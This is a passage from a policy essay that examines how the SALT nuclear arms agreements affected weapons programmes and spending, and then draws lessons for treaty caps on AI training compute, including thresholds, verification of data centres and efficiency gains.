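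The Joint Chiefs, too, accepted SALT on condition that research and development on new strategic weapons would continue, according to the Department of Defense history. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) writes that Laird, the Joint Chiefs and the SALT delegation all considered the 1972 agreements unsatisfactory by themselves. Some of their conditions did not involve buying weapons, such as the delegation's demand for fuller limits on offensive arms within five years.

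There is therefore strong evidence that officials asked for weapons in return for their support. It is harder to show that the agreements gave them anything they would not have had otherwise. Nixon wanted Trident and the B-1 regardless of Laird's threat, and both programmes were under way before the signing.

The same is true of the most important weapons on both sides. American MIRV tests began 15 months before SALT did. Within a year of the signing of the agreements in May 1972, an official told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union was testing three new ICBMs (State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*). One had flown before the signing, and the other two first flew after it. Large missiles take years to develop, so Soviet designers must have started work on all three well before the signing, though perhaps not before the talks opened. At the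 same meeting, Admiral Moorer said that the United States had tested only its existing missiles since the signing.

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed research at the Pentagon under Eisenhower and Kennedy, explained in *Race to Oblivion* why new weapons programmes start. He blamed scientists and contractors who promoted new technology, and officials who prepared for exaggerated threats. He also thought the United States had set the pace for most of the competition by acting first. His book appeared in 1970, before any SALT agreement, but its argument weakens the charge that SALT encouraged more weapons. If the pressures he described were as strong as he believed, new weapons would have had sponsors even without the talks.

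But Congress also votes on a programme's budget every year. In June 1972 Nixon described Congress as the real limit on American strategic forces. He said that the Joint Chiefs were "flatly against a crash program" for submarines, and that it was unrealistic to expect the defence budget to rise by $20 billion so that the country could catch up with the Soviet Union. On this view, the agreements imposed no limits that Congress would not have imposed anyway by refusing money. If he was right, an argument that persuaded a few members of Congress could affect American forces more than the ceiling did.

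### Bargaining chips that survived

Arms talks could themselves become a reason to build weapons, as with Safeguard, which by 1972 had support in Congress mainly as a bargaining chip. Scoville (1977), a former CIA and arms control official, thought this had become a general pattern, with the process of reaching agreements used to justify starting or continuing advanced weapons. He noted that the talks took so long that technology moved ahead during them. He also argued that agreements sometimes led to expanded programmes. His example was the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. To get the Joint Chiefs' support for it, President Kennedy had promised a vigorous programme of underground tests.

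The United States did trade Safeguard for strict limits on Soviet missile defences. Supporters of bargaining chips can fairly count this as a success, although Congress had paid for a site that operated for only a few months.

Long-range cruise missiles turned out differently. In 1973 Kissinger encouraged the Pentagon to keep developing them, partly to have something to trade. By 1975 the Pentagon had found uses for them and did not want to give them up. "We cannot abandon these types of weapons," Schlesinger said. His deputy, William Clements, boasted that they drove the Soviets "up the wall". The programme gave Washington bargaining power because Moscow badly wanted to restrict it, but by then many American officials valued the missiles more than what the Soviet Union might offer in return.

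The other side will take a bargaining chip seriously only if it is a real weapons programme. But a real programme acquires engineers, a budget and commanders who plan to use it, which makes it harder to give up. The Navy was not interested in putting cruise missiles on surface ships, so offering to give them up was easy but not much of a concession.

American leaders also tried to bargain with weapons they had not yet started to build. Kissinger told Brezhnev in October 1974 that without an agreement the United States would increase its forces. At Vladivostok, Ford told Brezhnev that he would soon have to decide on the American defence budget, and he thought this had helped. If Brezhnev took the threat seriously, the United States gained something without building anything. But Kissinger believed that no agreement would be possible once the Soviets saw what Congress was doing to the defence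 budget.

The argument is still current. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (Cooper, 2025) argues for building up American negotiating leverage with Russia and China. The experience of the 1970s suggests that a government following this advice should decide early which weapons it would actually give up, and in exchange for what.

This is what happened to the main weapons that American officials connected with the agreements:

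| Weapon | Connection with SALT | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Bargaining chip | One site finished, then closed in 1975–76 |
| Washington missile defence | Recommended by Laird and the Joint Chiefs | Never built |
| Trident submarine | Laird's condition in 1972 | First boat in service in 1981 |
| B-1 bomber | Laird's condition in 1972 | Carter cancelled production in 1977, Reagan revived it in 1981 |
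| Air-launched cruise missile | Partly a bargaining chip | On B-52s from 1982 |
| M-X missile | Schlesinger's hedge if SALT failed | Carter approved full development in June 1979, 50 missiles placed in silos from 1986 |
| More than 550 Minuteman IIIs | Schlesinger's response if SALT failed | Force stayed at 550 |

The programs that survived were mostly new offensive weapons. The timing of Carter's decision to build the M-X is the most suspicious, because he made it days before he signed SALT II, when he needed the votes of senators who thought the treaty favoured Moscow. But he also had military reasons, since Soviet missiles were becoming more of a threat to Minuteman. Such bargains did not always last. Laird had demanded the B-1 in 1972, and Carter cancelled it five years later while he was trying to conclude SALT II.

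### What the agreements did to spending

The Ford administration responded to the charge that Vladivostok would cost money by saying that the accord required no spending beyond existing plans and avoided the cost of matching a larger Soviet build-up. At his press conference, Ford predicted that strategic spending would stay about the same, apart from inflation. He mentioned the B-1 and Trident as new weapons that would replace old ones.

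The prediction is hard to test exactly because nobody fixed the starting point. One reporter put current strategic spending at $15 billion a year. Another later asked Ford whether he had said $18 billion, and he replied that this was "in that ball park". The second figure is 20 per cent higher than the first. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt noted that both Ford and Schlesinger had said the strategic budget would probably not rise in constant dollars, but they left this out of the fact sheet because the question was so complicated. Instead, they used what they called the "less arguable" statement about existing plans.

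The Pentagon had a narrower budget category for strategic forces, which left out much of the spending on research, intelligence and communications. Adjusted for inflation, spending in this category was far lower in the 1970s than in the early 1960s, when the United States was building most of its missiles. It kept falling for most of the 1970s and rose steeply only in the 1980s. So American spending on strategic forces did not surge after either the Interim Agreement or Vladivostok. Wohlstetter (1974), a prominent American strategist, was already questioning whether there was a strategic arms race at all.

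The low budgets count against the claim that SALT caused a large American build-up. They don't show that SALT saved money, because spending would probably have fallen anyway once the silos and submarines were complete, and it might have fallen further if officials had not been able to cite the talks. The United States also added thousands of warheads on a modest budget by putting MIRVs in launchers it already had.

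Schlesinger's plans for a world without SALT offer another way to judge the effect on spending. In August 1975 he sent Ford a memorandum on what to do if the talks failed. According to the Department of Defense history, he wanted an extra $3 billion for fiscal year 1977, $2 billion of it for strategic forces. This would have increased strategic spending by 11 to 13 per cent, depending on which of the press conference figures one uses. The strategic part of his list included:

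- funding for two Trident submarines, and faster development of the Trident II missile
- a higher production rate for the B-1
- earlier deployment of cruise missiles from aircraft and ships
- faster development of a large mobile ICBM
- more Minuteman IIIs than the planned 550
- satellite navigation and manoeuvring warheads, to improve accuracy

Schlesinger's request for more money if there was no agreement supports the administration's claim that SALT II would save money. But nearly all of what he wanted to fund was already under development, and he mainly wanted to speed up that work rather than add new weapons. Much of it would therefore have continued under an agreement.

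The talks did stall in early 1976, but Ford had little hope of getting the money. When the Pentagon undercut his negotiating position that January, he said that Rumsfeld and Brown could try to get the money themselves once SALT had failed. The Air Force never deployed the additional Minutemen, Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, and the first Trident submarine did not enter service until 1981. The failure to finish a treaty seems to have changed American programmes about as little as the accord had. The test is imperfect because both governments kept negotiating and roughly observed the existing limits, so Congress never faced the complete breakdown that Schlesinger had in mind.

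### Respectable arsenals and public pressure

Alva Myrdal, a Swedish minister who had spent years at the disarmament talks in Geneva, distrusted the superpowers' arms control efforts. Her book *The Game of Disarmament* appeared in January 1976, while Ford's negotiators were still trying to turn the Vladivostok accord into a treaty. According to a contemporary review, she saw the arms race as a cynical game that the two superpowers played against the rest of the world, and accused them of conspiring to institutionalize it. Kirkus Reviews adds that she held both equally responsible for the danger of nuclear war, but blamed the United States for starting the build-up and for sabotaging several major openings for disarmament.

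If Myrdal was right, the governments that signed a ceiling near existing forces got what they wanted, because they could keep their arsenals while claiming to have dealt with the problem. Schelling made almost the opposite criticism, that the negotiators had no coherent idea of what they were trying to achieve.

Cameron (2020) gives her some support, arguing that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their dominance of the international system. But he thinks they did so to prevent war, because both feared that such challenges could bring them into conflict. The word "conspiracy" also fits the negotiating record badly. Washington and Moscow spent most of 1973 and 1974 making offers designed to stop the other side's missiles and protect their own. They shared an interest in keeping large arsenals but did not trust each other enough to run the arms race together.

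Myrdal's claim about the effect on public opinion has better support, at least as a description of what officials wanted. At the National Security Council meeting of 2 December 1974, Clements said that the public wanted some reductions. He suggested emphasizing that further talks would start by 1980 and that the two sides had first needed to cap the arms race. Kissinger agreed, but he wanted to speak "calmly" about reductions and not seem too anxious for them, because the administration first had to support its defence budget and because Moscow might think Washington already wanted to change the accord. The promise of future cuts was useful to officials who were trying to fund the current programme.

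There is less evidence that this worked. Several senators responded to Vladivostok by demanding earlier reductions, and the administration soon said in its fact sheet that it supported "the earliest possible negotiations". Vladivostok's high ceiling seems to have drawn attention to how many weapons would remain.

Public protest grew much larger in the early 1980s, when a mass movement in the United States rallied around a nuclear freeze, as Miller noted in 1984. By then the Senate had shelved SALT II and Reagan was increasing military spending. Ongoing talks may have reassured people during the 1970s, or Reagan's build-up may have frightened them. The timing fits both explanations, which are difficult to separate because the talks broke down just as the build-up began. The movement mainly demanded that both countries stop where they were, as the 1972 agreement had required for missile launchers,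 but the freeze would also have covered warheads and bombers and ended testing and production.

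## What the record implies for a limit on AI training

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust the billions of numbers it contains until it performs better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Several groups have proposed that governments limit training compute by treaty, because they fear that more powerful AI could cause catastrophes as severe as human extinction. Some of the proposed limits are above the largest publicly known training run and others are far below it, so the proposals raise much the same question as the SALT ceilings.

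### What a training cap would count

The compute that goes into a model depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they run and for how long. The usual unit is Nvidia's H100 chip, which in practice can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A developer with 100,000 of them running for 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months, would use:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁷ seconds = 10²⁷ FLOP

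Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what trained models can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits training compute instead. Similarly, the SALT negotiators counted launchers because satellites could not see warheads.

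A cap on training compute forbids any run that uses more than a set amount. Many proposals also include a lower threshold that only triggers duties, such as reporting a run or getting a licence for it. A developer can cross such a threshold and still carry out its plans, so slack is a useful measure only for caps.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight unofficial proposals for international agreements. Four give numerical caps: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical level. The last column of the table compares each cap with the largest publicly known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, which the research organisation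 Epoch AI estimates at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

| Proposal | Duties begin at | Cap | Cap compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | None given | 10²⁵ | 1/50 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 2 times |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 2 times |

The two higher caps are less alike than they look, because the proposals also set different limits on processing speed. Aguirre would allow 10²⁰ operations a second, so a training run could reach 10²⁷ operations in about four months. *A Narrow Path* would allow a tenth of that speed, so the same run would take more than three years. In practice, that speed limit would stop most developers long before they reached the cap.

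### Where to set the number and when to change it

Scher and colleagues describe their cap of 10²⁴ as slightly below the training runs of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at 3×10²⁴. That description doesn't fit Grok 4, which used 500 times the proposed limit. By their count, 50 to 100 models were above the cap by mid-2025. They chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because it leaves a buffer against better training methods.

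The draft would let a technical body propose changes to the cap. In an emergency, the body's director could change the cap at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The technical body would also test models trained under the limits to see whether the limits needed revision, and all the parties would meet for a review every three years.

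According to Scher and colleagues, requiring consensus would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it would also let either government veto a lower cap, which may be needed because a fixed cap becomes looser as training methods improve.

The July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses when to raise or end a compute limit but proposes no number. Under its plan, the agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would work out what conditions developers and governments must meet before the limit could rise. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

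Finke would also let a party withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly starting to catch up. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make the departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Finke also warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing for larger training runs. The 1972 freeze had this weakness, because it came up for review just as new American weapons were due.

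These proposals make little use of SALT. Scher and colleagues cite SALT I as a precedent for promising not to interfere with the other side's satellites, but their precedents for a cap below existing levels are START I and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap warships. Finke examines START I and the ABM Treaty, among others, but not the Interim Agreement or Vladivostok. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) treats SALT I only as an early case of verification without inspections. None of the three seems to draw a lesson from how high the SALT ceilings were, so any such lesson is an inference from the nuclear record.

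### How long a loose cap would stay loose

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six times. The time before a cap binds is then:

years = log(cap ÷ largest run) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Starting from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶, which was the largest estimate in September 2025, this gives:

| Growth each year | Cap of 10²⁷ binds after | Cap of 10²⁸ binds after |
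|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6 months | 26 months |
| 5 times | 5 months | 22 months |
| 6 times | 5 months | 20 months |

The Vladivostok ceiling, about 21 per cent above the American plan, could go a decade without constraining the United States because the country did not plan to expand its force. If training compute grows fivefold each year, a cap set 21 per cent above the largest training run would bind in about six weeks. To leave the same margin after ten years of such growth, governments would have to set the cap near 6×10³³ FLOP, about 12 million times the compute used for Grok 4.

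A high cap on training would therefore work more like a freeze with a delayed start than like the Vladivostok ceiling. A cap of 10²⁸ would initially be 9.5×10²⁷ above the largest run. Two years later, the largest run on the trend would be 1.25×10²⁸, which exceeds the cap by 2.5×10²⁷. This makes a high cap more promising for AI than it was for missiles, because it could begin to restrain developers within a few years without requiring them to give up anything when they sign.

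This calculation uses an unconstrained projection of a trend, not anyone's plan, and the trend may not last. In an analysis of training times, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. It says total growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips instead. But even if compute only tripled each year, a cap of 10²⁸ would bind in less than three years.

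Construction plans provide a partial check. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the site could do at least 2.25×10²⁷ FLOP a month. It could pass a cap of 10²⁷ in two weeks and one of 10²⁸ in about four and a half months, if its operators devoted the whole site to a single run. They may never do so, but the capacity developers expect to have is enough to make 10²⁷ a tight limit.

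The starting figure is also old. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026, although the trend implied that someone would complete a run of about 2.5×10²⁷ by that September. Either growth has slowed or developers have not disclosed their largest runs. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ before June 2027, notes that the exact figures are often proprietary. A government that proposed 10²⁷ today as a generous first limit might unknowingly be asking some developers to cut back.

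### Better training under a fixed cap

A compute cap has a counting problem like the one MIRVs created for SALT. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls to a third each year, because developers find better methods. At that rate, after three years a developer could do with one operation what used to take 27 (3 × 3 × 3). The table shows how this would affect a cap of 10²⁷ operations, and how far governments would have to lower the cap to keep the permitted capability the same.

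| Years after signature | What the fixed cap is worth at the original efficiency | Cap needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×10²⁷ | 1×10²⁷ |
| 1 | 3×10²⁷ | 3.3×10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.7×10²⁸ | 3.7×10²⁵ |
| 5 | 2.4×10²⁹ | 4.1×10²⁴ |

MIRVs weakened the limits on launchers much more slowly than gains in training efficiency could weaken a compute cap. During the five years of the Interim Agreement, the United States increased the warheads on its 1,710 missile launchers by about 75 per cent. If training efficiency tripled every year, a fixed compute cap would allow the equivalent of 243 times as much training compute after five years. Throw weight also limited the number of warheads a missile could carry, whereas training efficiency has no obvious limit of this kind.

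The estimate of threefold improvement is a historical average and could be wrong for the next few years. If the compute needed halved each year, the factor after three years would be 8 instead of 27, and if it fell to a fifth each year, the factor would be 125. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A schedule that lowered the cap by a fixed proportion each year would not account for such a jump.

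A binding cap would still slow progress. Compute is growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so the largest run's effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as extra compute, grows about 15-fold a year. Once the cap stopped the growth in compute, that rate would fall to threefold. It might fall further if developers need ever larger runs to discover better methods, or stay above threefold if they moved money and researchers from building larger models to improving efficiency. Gerard Smith worried in 1969 that partial limits on missiles would shift effort in the same way, and Finke similarly says that a compute limit would not pause AI development even if it were below today's usual levels.

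Scher and colleagues would try to stop this progress as well. Their draft restricts research into better training methods and requires larger runs to use approved techniques. This is roughly like banning MIRV flight tests as well as freezing launchers. It would address the counting problem directly, but it would require far more of governments than a cap does, including monitoring what researchers work on as well as what data centres run.

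The draft agreement also sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. Without this limit, a developer could keep improving an old model that was already over the cap, much as the Interim Agreement let both sides fit MIRVs to missiles they already had.

SALT limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads each could carry. A cap on the size of each training run would leave the opposite gap, because it would not limit the number of runs. A company could train hundreds of models just under the cap. It is unclear whether that would be as dangerous as training one much larger model, but the gap would give developers a reason to keep adding chips.

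### Data centres, silos and hidden runs

The data centre is the nearest equivalent to a missile silo. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this evidence is thin. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, and the largest sites are about as hard to hide as a missile field.

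It is hard to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or running old ones for customers, just as it is hard to count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power a company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five of the largest developers, combining the computing power they use for research, training and day-to-day operation of models. Such estimates help in judging what a company could train, but they don't prove what it did train.

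The SALT governments could agree on a launcher ceiling without letting inspectors in. Even a very loose training cap would require some way to check what the chips are doing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval for any run above 10²² FLOP. Governments that wanted to rely on satellites would have to limit something satellites can see, such as the number or size of large data centres.

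Hidden data centres are a further problem. Scher and colleagues calculate how long groups of chips of different sizes would take to reach their cap, and the same speeds can be applied to higher ones:

| Hidden H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |

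This is a good argument for a high cap. A country could break a limit of 10²⁴ in less than two weeks with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building, but it would need about 100,000 chips to break a limit of 10²⁷ within months. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be difficult to hide, but that inspectors could not rule one out if a government was determined to conceal it. They calculate that perhaps a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have no traceable owner.

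Rising efficiency would reduce this advantage too. If governments lowered a cap of 10²⁷ to 3.7×10²⁵ after three years to hold capability steady, 10,000 hidden chips could reach the lower cap in about six weeks.

Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them. Negotiators in the 1970s lacked this advantage, since the United States had no such access to Soviet missile factories.

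### Private plans and national leads

In 1974 Kissinger could tell Ford how many launchers and bombers the United States planned to have. Private companies do most of the leading AI training, and their governments may not know the companies' plans for next year. An American president could therefore agree to a limit without knowing how much room it left American companies to grow, let alone Chinese ones.

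Companies would also worry about losing trade secrets to inspectors. SALT offers little guidance here because its limits applied to government weapons. Baker finds a closer precedent in inspections of civilian nuclear plants under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear powers helped ease this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection.

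An equal cap would also affect the leading country first. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. If that gap reflected compute, American developers would reach a cap about seven months before Chinese developers and then have to wait while the Chinese caught up. Washington rejected Brezhnev's offer on MIRVed missiles in March 1974 partly for the same reason. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their agreement. A high cap would only postpone this problem.

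The biggest difference from missiles is that lowering a training limit later could not undo what developers had done under the higher one. START I reduced arsenals because the United States and the Soviet Union could dismantle weapons they had built under earlier limits. Once a developer publishes a trained model, nobody can recall every copy. Scher and colleagues do not propose stopping people from using published models that exceed their cap, because they consider it unworkable. If a model trained under a loose first cap turned out to be dangerous, lowering the cap afterwards would only stop developers from training larger ones.

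### Whether to start with a loose cap

Baker provides the best support for starting small. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems he studied followed a weaker one, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with legal powers that governments could quickly extend later. A loose cap could be a way to do this, since companies would have less reason to resist inspections that did not interfere with their plans.

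But the early system does not have to include a high cap. The INF Treaty introduced inspections together with a complete ban. Scher and colleagues suggest a sequence in which the United States and China first share information, then notify each other of large training runs, and later agree on limits. Notification would require them to settle what counts as a training run and how to measure it. The SALT negotiators left similar definitions to their successors, but governments could settle these without declaring any level of compute acceptable.

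The risk that a cap would become a target seems modest. American forces did not grow to fill the Vladivostok ceiling, and AI companies already have commercial reasons to train larger models. A company might still cite the cap as evidence that anything below it was safe. The nuclear record gives more reason to worry about what officials would demand in return for their support. Laird asked for weapons in 1972, and officials today might ask for government help to build data centres, which would leave each country better prepared for very large training runs if the agreement ended. Scher and colleagues would let the executive council limit the yearly production of AI chips, partly to prevent such stockpiling.

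Requiring developers to report every training run above about 10²⁵ FLOP and open it to inspection therefore looks like a better first step than a 10²⁸ FLOP cap alone. The requirement would apply to the largest current runs from the first day and give governments the information they need to choose a cap.

If governments also wanted a cap, they would do better to agree at the outset on a schedule for lowering it. SALT II scheduled one small cut in its ceiling, of about 6 per cent. A compute cap would have to fall much faster, to about a third of the previous year's level each year if the current efficiency estimate is right. With a schedule in place, neither Washington nor Beijing could loosen the limit just by vetoing a reduction.
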